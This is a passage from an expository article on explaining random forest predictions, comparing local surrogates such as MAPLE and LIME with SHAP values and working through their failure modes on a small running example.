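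*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a surrogate of this kind to get slopes from any fitted model, even one without usable slopes of its own, in order to put upper and lower bounds on predictions outside the range of the data. The weights come from a new forest, which cuts the data so that a polynomial fits well on each side of a cut. According to the paper, the estimated slopes may not equal those of the original model, if it has any. The lower bound can therefore exceed the upper one, in which case the method sets both to their average. *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) smooths fitted models in a similar way.

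Plumb and colleagues fit MAPLE to another model's predictions when they want to explain that model, and they compared it with LIME in this role. When they fit it to the outcomes instead, MAPLE is itself the predictive model, and its slopes produced the prediction. At the query in the running example, MAPLE with both features predicts 22.9, and raising x1 by one unit adds 4.33 to that prediction. The explanation is exact until the input crosses a cut and the weights change.

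MAPLE's slopes explain a decision only if the decision is based on MAPLE's prediction. A bank that replaced its forest with MAPLE could give applicants the slopes behind its decisions. If the bank kept the forest and printed MAPLE's slopes beside the forest's prediction, the slopes would come from a model it hadn't used to make the decision.

### Reasons for wanting the slopes anyway

Most of these methods were not designed to explain a forest. Friedberg and colleagues wanted better predictions, especially near the edge of the data, where a query's neighbours all lie on one side and their plain average is biased. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) uses local linear forests for the same reason, because regression discontinuity designs compare outcomes on the two sides of a boundary, such as an eligibility threshold, and need accurate estimates where each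 side's data ends. *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability* (2025) proposes a locally linear model and uses a random forest to estimate it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman do want to interpret the forest. They assume that it predicts well and look for a simpler model that approximates it and comes with standard errors. They argue that public health officials already know how to read a linear model, and that their method works with any standard forest, while the methods of Friedberg and colleagues require a specially built one. Wycoff wants slopes because they let researchers use tools from other fields on trees, such as methods that find the combinations of features to which a function is most sensitive.

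Whether the slopes should describe the forest or the world depends on what the user needs to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same choice for SHAP values with two examples. An applicant refused a loan needs to know how the bank's model responds, even if the model is wrong about the world. A biologist who uses a model to find genes that affect a cancer drug's success cares about the genes, and would accept another model that predicted equally well.

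## How does LIME explain a prediction, and where does it fail?

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates how a model responds to its inputs by querying the model. It needs only predictions, so it works the same way for a forest, a neural network or a model on someone else's server. Ribeiro and colleagues based it on the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may look like a straight line near one input.

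### The algorithm

LIME picks, from a family of simple models, the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum over artificial points z:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )², with πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. The explanation g takes as input only z′, a simplified version of z made of zeros and ones. For a text, z′ records which of the original words remain, and Ω limits the explanation to at most K words. Finding the best K words would take too long, so LIME first selects words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. It then refits the coefficients without the penalty.

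The public software for tables makes several further choices by default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set them out and analyse the version without feature selection:

1. Divide each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial points. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value inside it from a bell curve matched to the training values there.
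3. Get the model's prediction at every artificial point.
4. For each point and feature, record a 1 if the point falls in the same bin as the input and a 0 if it doesn't.
5. Give each point the weight exp( −m / (2ν²) ), where m is the number of features on which its bin differs from the input's and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from the zeros and ones. Its coefficients are the explanation.

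A coefficient therefore compares points inside a range with points outside it, rather than giving a slope. If LIME gives a coefficient of 4 to "floor area between 50 and 70", the model predicts about 4 more for artificial flats in that range than for artificial flats outside it. For a classifier, LIME explains the probability of one class. The method is fast. With 5,000 points, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

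### LIME on the running example

The running example is small enough to work out what the default settings return. The quartiles cut x1 at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and x2 at 2.25, 5 and 7.75. A value on a boundary belongs to the lower bin, so the query (5, 4) lies in the second bin of both features. All the artificial points from one bin end up on the same side of every cut in the forest. If every point counts equally, the coefficients are then simple differences between averages:

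| | Average prediction in the query's bin | Average in the other three bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 between 2.5 and 5 | 21.67 | 22.33 | −0.67 |
| x2 between 2.25 and 5 | 22.42 | 22.08 | +0.33 |

The default weights change each coefficient by less than 0.02. Moving x1 by 3 in either direction changes the forest's prediction by roughly 10, but a reader of LIME's coefficients would conclude that neither feature matters much. LIME misses the effect because it records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the query. The query's bin is in the middle, with lower predictions on one side and higher predictions on the other, so the differences cancel when LIME groups the two sides together.

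The bins cause a second error. At the input (2.8, 4) the forest predicts 12.33, almost 10 less than at the query. Both inputs fall in the same bins, so LIME explains them identically, and its surrogate predicts 21.9 for both. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any model, two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise.

### Why no spacing is right for a step function

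The user can turn the bins off and have LIME fit slopes in the original units. Then the answer depends on how widely the artificial points are spread. To see how, hold x2 at 4, take three values of x1 centred on 5, and fit a line through the forest's predictions:

| Spacing | Values of x1 | Predictions | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 22, 22, 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 8 | 12.33, 22, 33.33 | 3.5 |
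| 4 | 1, 5, 9 | 12.33, 22, 33.33 | 2.6 |

The slope is zero until the outer points cross the cuts at 3 and 7. After that it equals 10.5 divided by the spacing, so it jumps to almost 5.25 and then falls as the spacing grows.

For a smooth function, any small enough spacing gives nearly the same slope, because the slopes approach the derivative as the spacing shrinks. A forest's slopes approach zero at almost every input, which is uninformative. At wider spacings, the slope is the size of the jumps divided by a distance that the user chose. Each slope in the table correctly summarises the forest over its own range, but nothing in the forest makes one range better than another. The user therefore has to choose the range, for instance by asking about a change that an applicant could actually make.

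With its default settings, LIME is hardly local. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives the default kernel width as ¾√d for d features. At that width, an artificial point that differs from the input on every feature still gets 41% of the weight of a point that shares all the input's bins. With ten features, only about one artificial point in a million shares all the bins, so a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly contain none.

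Shrestha and colleagues say that a width this large can't count as truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg, who give a slightly larger default of √(0.75d), still recommend large widths, because at small ones the coefficients shrink towards zero and behave erratically. Both points are fair, because a large width makes LIME steadier by averaging the model over nearly the whole range of the data.

### What LIME recovers for linear models

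Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, as the number of artificial points grows, the coefficients approach fixed, calculable values. Some of the results are reassuring. A feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so LIME's explanation of a forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.

If the model is linear with slope λ for some feature, the coefficient is

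λ × ( feature's average in the input's bin − mean of its averages in the other bins )

The coefficient is proportional to the slope λ, as it should be, but the bracket can be negative or zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input at 1 gets a coefficient of 3.33λ, and an input at −1 gets −3.33λ, although the slope is the same. With five bins, both inputs get a coefficient of zero, however large λ is, because they lie in the central bin, whose average is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by simulating a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. Changing the kernel width doesn't help, because the width doesn't appear in the formula.

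The width does matter in a simplified LIME that weights points by their actual distance from the input, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had analysed first. There, a linear model's coefficient vanishes if

ν² = σ² × (ξ − m) / (m − μ)

where ξ is the input's value, m is the middle of its bin, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an input at 0.5 lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67, and the fatal width is about 0.69. At that width, the weighted average of the feature is the same inside the bin as outside it, so the regression finds no difference to report. They tested the model 10x1 − 10x2, in which both features matter equally. A width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and a width of 0.53 made the second one disappear.

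### What it returns for trees

A tree or forest is constant on boxes, which allowed Garreau and von Luxburg to calculate LIME's coefficients for it too. If all points count equally, the coefficient of feature j is

average prediction where feature j is in the input's bin − average prediction everywhere else

The table shows this calculation for the running example. With the default weights, a box's contribution is also multiplied by exp( −1 / (2ν²) ) for every feature on which the box lies outside the input's bins. The weight depends on the number of mismatched features, regardless of how far away the box lies.

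Distant boxes can therefore count as near. For example, a model with two features might predict 1 inside one box of LIME's four-by-four grid and 0 everywhere else. Suppose an input is in the same x1 bin as that box but at the other end of x2. The model's prediction is constant around this input, but LIME gives x1 about two thirds of the score it would get inside the box. Garreau and von Luxburg call such results artefacts. They expect these artefacts to be less visible with many features, because fewer boxes then line up with the input.

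A linear surrogate also cannot represent interactions, because it has only one coefficient per feature. At the input (2, 4) in the running example, the forest predicts 12.33. It would predict 13 if x2 were above 5, so the low x2 lowers the prediction. LIME's default settings still give the low x2 a score of +0.24, because a low x2 raises the forest's prediction at larger values of x1, and those cases dominate the average. A kernel width below about 0.6 would make the score negative. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a coefficient change sign in the same way when they varied the width for a smooth model of wine quality. They find this worrying, because a user who sees only one width cannot tell that another would reverse the conclusion.

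### Random noise, unreal points and fit scores

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. One source is that every run draws new artificial points. In the running example, with 5,000 equally weighted points, the coefficient of +0.33 for x2 has a standard error of about 0.24, so it comes out negative in roughly one run in twelve. Four times as many points would halve the standard error, and forests are quick to query, so this is the easiest of LIME's failures to fix. But more points only make the coefficients more precise, and the score for x1 would settle at −0.67, which is still misleading.

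The artificial points can also be unlike any real data, because LIME draws each feature separately. Suppose five features of a flat, such as floor area and number of rooms, always fall in the same quartile as one another. Only one artificial flat in 256 would then have a combination of quartiles that occurs in the data. A forest still makes predictions for the others, since its leaves cover the whole space, but the leaves they fall in may contain only very different flats. LIME fits its surrogate to these predictions as well. Someone can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

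Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the artificial points and showing users the result. This would expose the poor fit at the query in the running example, where the surrogate explains less than 1% of the variation in the forest's predictions. At (2, 4), with equal weights, it explains about 60%, but that score covers the whole grid. It reflects the contrast between low values of x1 and all the others, and gives little information about what happens near the input. A good fit to LIME's artificial points is also no evidence of a good fit to real ones.

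Ribeiro and colleagues had independent evidence that LIME finds the right features. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify product reviews, using at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The result doesn't carry over to tables of numbers, because a word is either present or absent and so has no middle bin in which effects can cancel.

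### Sampling closer and fitting curves

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants of LIME. Most keep the linear surrogate and change how LIME samples or weights the artificial points. Recent work has also replaced the surrogate.

Shrestha and colleagues changed both, and they are the ones who tested the result on forests. Their method, HF-LIME, draws points from a ball around the input, with more of them close to the centre, instead of drawing them from the whole feature space and weighting them afterwards. It then fits a curve made of hinges, which are functions such as max(0, x1 − 7) that are flat on one side of a point and rise in a straight line on the other. An earlier method called LEMON uses the same ball with a linear surrogate, so the comparison separates the two changes. These are the typical errors in predicting a 200-tree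 forest's class probabilities, at LIME's default width:

| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

Across all the models and widths tested, HF-LIME's error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. For forests, most of the improvement comes from the sampling. Part of the improvement may come from the test, because the test points were drawn from the ball and LIME had fitted its surrogate to a wider region.

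HF-LIME leaves the choice of width to the user. On the Wine data, its error for the forest ranges from 0.005 at a width of 0.1 to 0.065 at the default. The smaller error is weak evidence of a good fit, because a constant might do nearly as well over so short a distance. The points are also still unrealistic, because the ball extends equally in every direction regardless of how the features are related.

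The curve's low errors also don't show that the feature scores people see are any good. Shrestha and colleagues take each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combine the contributions for each feature. But the hinge max(0, x1 − 7) has no effect at x1 = 5, whatever its coefficient. And a straight line with slope 1 consists of two hinges with coefficients of +1 and −1, so if combining means adding, the line would get a score of zero.

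### Neural decision trees

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's artificial points, rewrite it as a small neural network, and replace each sharp cut with a smooth transition. They then train this network further, which adjusts all the cuts together. They use it to explain a neural network with four hidden layers. In the table, fit is the share of variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate explains (R²). Stability is the average similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs, where 1 means the explanations point in the same direction.

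| Dataset | Fit, linear | Fit, ordinary tree | Fit, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |

The neural tree fitted better than the linear surrogate on all of the eight datasets except Ames Housing. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of that improvement. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that lower stability can help, since more varied explanations raise the chance of finding the most faithful one. That isn't much use to someone who sees only one explanation and can't tell whether it is the faithful one.

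A surrogate tree can represent interactions and jumps, so it avoids the failures that come from fitting a straight line. But the artificial points are no more realistic, the user still has to choose a neighbourhood, and the fit scores still come from perturbed points. A surrogate tree with enough cuts could reproduce the forest exactly, as one with six leaves would in the running example, but for a forest of 500 trees it would be as hard to read as the forest itself.

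### Searching for the decision boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) places the artificial points where the model changes its decision. It starts with 150 random points close to the input. From each one, it searches for a very small change that makes the model predict a different class, and then for another that restores the original class. The two resulting points lie just on either side of the decision boundary. The explanation is a logistic regression fitted to all the pairs.

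On six datasets and three kinds of neural network, the best version of the method Khadka and colleagues tested had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. This gap is hard to interpret, because they scored each method on points from its own kind of neighbourhood, and LIME's is much wider. The best version was also somewhat more stable. When they slightly changed an input and compared the five most important features before and after, the overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one) averaged 0.915, against 0.878 for LIME.

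They also tested CALIME, which is designed to make the artificial points realistic by learning how the features cause one another. Its R² was 0.612, better than LIME's, but its overlap was only 0.435 and it took nearly a minute per explanation.

Looking for the boundary replaces an arbitrary distance with a meaningful one, the distance to a different decision. Suppose a bank approved an application when the running example's forest predicted more than 20. The nearest change of decision from the query is at x1 = 3, so the pairs would lie around that cut, and the explanation would correctly pick out x1. With a threshold of 25, the pairs would lie around x1 = 7 instead. The method doesn't describe how the prediction behaves between the input and the boundary, and a forest that predicts a number has no boundary until someone chooses a threshold.

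It is also harder to use on forests than on neural networks. Three of the four search methods that Khadka and colleagues tried follow the model's gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a forest. The fourth needs only the model's predictions. On the neural networks, it had an average R² of 0.831 and an overlap of 0.901. It took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

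## What do SHAP values say about a forest, and where do they mislead?

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, needs no neighbourhood around the input. In the running example, the forest predicts 22 at the query and averages 22.33 over the six training points, so SHAP divides the difference of −0.33 between x1 and x2.

### The Shapley formula

The rule for dividing comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should share it, given what each smaller group could earn alone. In his solution, the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when they join. That change depends on who joined earlier, so a player's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

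In SHAP, the features are the players. The payoff is a value function v(S), the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in the set S. With d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S and j) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Along any order, the changes add up to the whole difference, so

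φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = prediction at x − average prediction

Calculating v(S) requires values for the features outside S. A common choice is to take them from a set of real inputs, called the background. With the six training points as background, the running example gives:

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 22.33 |
| x1 = 5 | 21.67 |
| x2 = 4 | 22.56 |
| Both | 22 |

If x1 is added first, it lowers the average by 0.67, and x2 then raises it by 0.33. If x2 is added first, it raises the average by 0.22, and x1 then lowers it by 0.56. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of its two changes, −0.61 for x1 and +0.28 for x2. LIME's default settings gave almost the same scores, −0.67 and +0.33.

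Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three conditions that only Shapley values satisfy together. A player who never changes the payoff gets zero, players who always make the same difference get equal values, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. They note that game theorists consider the last condition, additivity, the most questionable of the three. Additivity is convenient for a forest because one can explain each tree separately and average the results.

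### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of possible feature sets doubles with each added feature, from four with two features to about a billion with 30. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that is fast for every model.

KernelSHAP works for any model and estimates the values by regression. It samples some of the sets, calculates v for each, and fits

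v(S) ≈ v(no features) + sum of φⱼ over the features in S

KernelSHAP gives each set S of known features the weight (d − 1) / [ C × |S| × (d − |S|) ], where d is the number of features and C is the number of sets of that size. It requires an exact fit when no features or all features are known. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, x1 alone changes the average by −0.67 and x2 alone by +0.22. These add up to −0.44, but the exact fit requires the coefficients to add up to −0.33, so the regression divides the missing 0.11 equally, which gives −0.61 and +0.28 again. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate, but it fits it to sets of known features instead of artificial points around the input.

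TreeSHAP avoids the sampling. Because a tree has a limited number of leaves, the algorithm can work out each leaf's contribution for all the sets together, without going through them one by one. *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* (2025), which uses TreeSHAP to explain a forest that predicts atmospheric density, describes how it computes the values tree by tree and then combines them. In the running example:

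| | x1 | x2 | Prediction minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Tree 2 | −6.50 | −0.83 | −7.33 |
| Tree 3 | +6.00 | +1.67 | +7.67 |
| Forest | −0.61 | +0.28 | −0.33 |

Trees 2 and 3 give x1 large values with opposite signs, which nearly cancel in the forest.

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values exactly for the value function it uses, so it has no surrogate model that could fit badly. If its values mislead someone about a forest, it is usually because they measure something other than what the person wanted to know.

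Approximate versions of SHAP can add further errors. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values for small decision trees trained on six public datasets. The software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions. This test is strict, since a tiny error can swap two features with nearly equal values, but the result is still a good reason to use an exact algorithm when the model is a forest.

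### Why x1 gets a value near zero

Along x1, the forest's prediction runs from 12.33 to 33.33, so a value of −0.61 looks far too small. The reason becomes clear if we use one training point at a time as the background. SHAP then divides the difference between the query's prediction and that point's prediction:

| Background | Its prediction | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.33 | +9.67 | 0 |
| B | 13 | +9.00 | 0 |
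| C | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 21.33 | 0 | +0.67 |
| E | 33.33 | −11.33 | 0 |
| F | 32 | −11.00 | +1.00 |
| Average | 22.33 | −0.61 | +0.28 |

The query's x1 is in the middle of the range. It raises the prediction compared with A and B and lowers it compared with E and F, and the average hides both effects.

Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as explaining why the model predicted this number instead of the average. They point out that the average may be a prediction that no input could receive. In the running example, the average is 22.33, and no input gets that prediction. Choosing the background data allows a more useful comparison. For instance, a rejected loan applicant could ask to be compared with people the bank accepted.

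A SHAP value near zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter, but people do draw that conclusion from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

Large values can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature,

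f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and a SHAP value of +2, and might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

SHAP values also depend on how one fills in the unknown features. Suppose the training data contain ten flats: four small with few rooms, four large with many rooms, one small with many rooms and one large with few rooms. A tree predicts a rent of 10 for any small flat, 20 for a large flat with few rooms and 40 for a large flat with many rooms. The average prediction is 23, so for a large flat with many rooms, SHAP divides the difference of 17 between the two features.

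If we know only that the flat is large, we can average over the number of rooms in two natural ways. The interventional average uses all flats, regardless of the link between size and number of rooms. Half of all flats have many rooms, so 20 and 40 get equal weight and the average is 30. The conditional average uses only large flats, four out of five of which have many rooms, so it is 36.

TreeSHAP's original version is called path-dependent. It sends the flat down the tree, and at a cut on an unknown feature it follows both branches, weighting each by its share of the training points. This makes the result depend on the order of the cuts:

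| Version | Only size known | Only rooms known | SHAP value of size | SHAP value of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 30 | 25 | 11 | 6 |
| Conditional | 36 | 34 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Path-dependent, size cut first | 36 | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| Path-dependent, rooms cut first | 30 | 34 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Every row adds up to 17. The two path-dependent rows are for trees that make the same prediction for every flat, but a different feature gets the larger value in each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists implementation invariance among the properties one might want, meaning that models with identical outputs get identical explanations. Path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks this property, so the interventional version seems safer for a forest.

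In the running example, all three versions give the same values. Each of the forest's six cells contains exactly one training point, so knowing a point's column reveals nothing about its row.

The interventional and conditional versions suit different purposes. Suppose the tree ignored the number of rooms and predicted 10 for small flats and 30 for large ones. For a large flat with many rooms, the interventional version gives size all 10 points of the difference from the average prediction. The conditional version gives size 7 and rooms 3, because a flat with many rooms is probably large. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the loan applicant needs the interventional version, which describes the model, and the biologist needs the conditional one, which also reflects relationships in the data. Conditional values can also help an auditor who suspects that a model uses one feature as a stand-in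 for another.

*Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about zeros, whose meaning depends entirely on the value function. A zero can describe the effect of knowing a feature on the expected prediction, the effect of changing the feature, or the feature's contribution to the model's accuracy. A study reporting that a feature had no importance should therefore state its value function.

Each version also has its own problems. Conditional values require an estimate of how every set of features relates to the rest. Kumar and colleagues show that they also change if someone adds a redundant feature. In the flats example, the conditional values were 9.5 for size and 7.5 for rooms. If the table gains a copy of the rooms column, size drops to 8.33, while rooms and its copy get 4.33 each and together outweigh size, although no prediction has changed. Two audits of the same model could therefore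 disagree about a sensitive feature merely because one included a duplicate.

Interventional values rely on unrealistic inputs, just as LIME does. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model whose third feature is always the product of the other two. Replacing one feature without the others creates inputs that can't occur, but the model's predictions for them still affect the explanation. They also describe an attack that exploits this with a model that discriminates against real people but makes fair predictions for the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates.

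### Inferring how the model responds

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general negative result. It covers every method whose scores add up to the prediction minus the average and which, for a model without interactions, scores each feature as if it were alone. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a user wants to tell from one feature's score which of two ways the model responds to that feature near the input, such as rising or falling. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then

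sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each of the two responses, in the worst case over all the models that have it. Someone who tossed a coin and ignored the explanation would reach the same limit.

A single feature is enough to show why. Suppose its values range evenly from 0 to 10, and the query is 5.5. With one feature, the SHAP value is simply the prediction minus the average. Here are four possible trees:

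| Tree near the query | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | Elsewhere | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Falling | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rising | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 13 | +7 |
| Falling | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 13 | +7 |

SHAP gives the same value to trees that respond in opposite ways, and different values to trees that respond identically near the query. These values are determined by predictions far from the query, which don't show how a tree responds nearby.

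The theorem requires a class that contains many functions made of connected straight pieces, so it doesn't directly apply to forests, whose predictions form flat steps. But the table shows that the same construction works with steps. A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns worst-case models, which real training data might rarely produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For simple models of the form a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they prove that under certain conditions the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the explanations showed which direction would raise the output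 and whether the feature had much effect.

SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, gradients and a version of LIME that sampled close to the input sometimes did much better. The tests didn't include forests, and they used small changes to the input, which favour local methods. Still, people often use SHAP to answer the kinds of questions tested.

They suggest querying the model directly. In an example with ten features and a model that changes smoothly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is easier for a forest because its cuts are stored in the model. One query between each pair of neighbouring cuts on a feature gives the forest's exact response to that feature, with the other features fixed.

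### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to criticize SHAP. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take, and call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to none of these sets. In one of their examples, a model with three binary features outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. The values of x1 and x2 already guarantee this, so x3 is irrelevant. If all eight inputs are equally likely, SHAP still gives x3 a value of +1/8, compared with −1/4 for x1 and −3/8 for x2.

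They then checked all 65,536 possible models with four such features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero SHAP value for at least one input, and in 61.72% an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because a model is counted even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Their figures imply that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of predictions. The share ranged from 3% to 59% for the decision trees they trained on the six datasets. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features.

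The value of 1/8 is calculated correctly. Among inputs with x3 = 1, the model outputs 1 three quarters of the time, compared with half the time overall, so x3 does raise the expected output. But changing x3 can't change this output while x1 and x2 stay the same. SHAP misleads only people who want to know what guarantees the decision, but that probably includes many who ask for an explanation.

The critics have softened their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) blamed only the value function. Its main example is a regression tree with two features that can be 0 or 1. The tree predicts 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it predicts −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), the prediction can't change unless x1 changes, but SHAP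 gives 0 to x1 and 1/4 to x2. Learning x1 raises the expected prediction by 1/4 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if x2 is known, so the two changes cancel when SHAP averages them.

They propose a value function that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction, within some tolerance, and 0 otherwise. In their example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. This function also works well at the query in the running example. If we treat changes of up to 1 as negligible, knowing x1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, so x1 again gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

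However, the new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. They also depend on the tolerance. With no tolerance, x1 and x2 would each get 1/2 in the running example. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute for some types of model whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed quickly.

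Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that needs less computation. They ran the usual SHAP software on a function that outputs 1 if the prediction stays similar and 0 if it doesn't. On six small trees from their earlier case studies, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. Those trees were known to cause trouble for SHAP, and they concede that the modified version has no general guarantee.

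Later papers keep both the criticism and the remedy. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model with two continuous features and shows that ordinary SHAP values are misleading there too, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features.

### Additive models and interactions

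*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) challenged SHAP's defenders to identify models for which its values provably don't mislead. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, had already proved a guarantee of this kind for additive models, which have the form

f(x) = constant + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + … + f_d(x_d)

The functions can have any shape, including steps. Interventional SHAP recovers each one exactly, apart from a constant that makes its average zero, even if the features are strongly related. Conditional SHAP does so only if the features are independent.

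This meets half of the critics' demand. In an additive model, a feature with no effect always gets a SHAP value of zero, but so does a feature with an effect whenever its contribution equals its average contribution.

The forest in the running example is nearly additive, and SHAP describes it well if we look at several inputs. With x2 at 4, the values for x1 are:

| | x1 = 2 | x1 = 5 | x1 = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
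| Prediction | 12.33 | 22 | 33.33 |
| SHAP value of x1 | −9.94 | −0.61 | +10.56 |

The SHAP value rises by 9.33 and then by 11.17, while the prediction rises by 9.67 and 11.33. A plot of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs can therefore show how the prediction responds to that feature, which a single value doesn't show. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that a single SHAP value doesn't depend on the input's neighbourhood at all, contrary to popular belief, and doesn't approximate the model near that input.

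SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. At the query in the running example, x1 contributes −0.67 on its own, x2 contributes +0.22, and their interaction adds 0.11. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so the SHAP values are again −0.61 for x1 and +0.28 for x2.

Two features can have the same SHAP value even when changing them would affect the prediction very differently. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features with averages of zero. If two features are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1, and each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.5. But adding 1 to the first feature would raise the prediction by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10.

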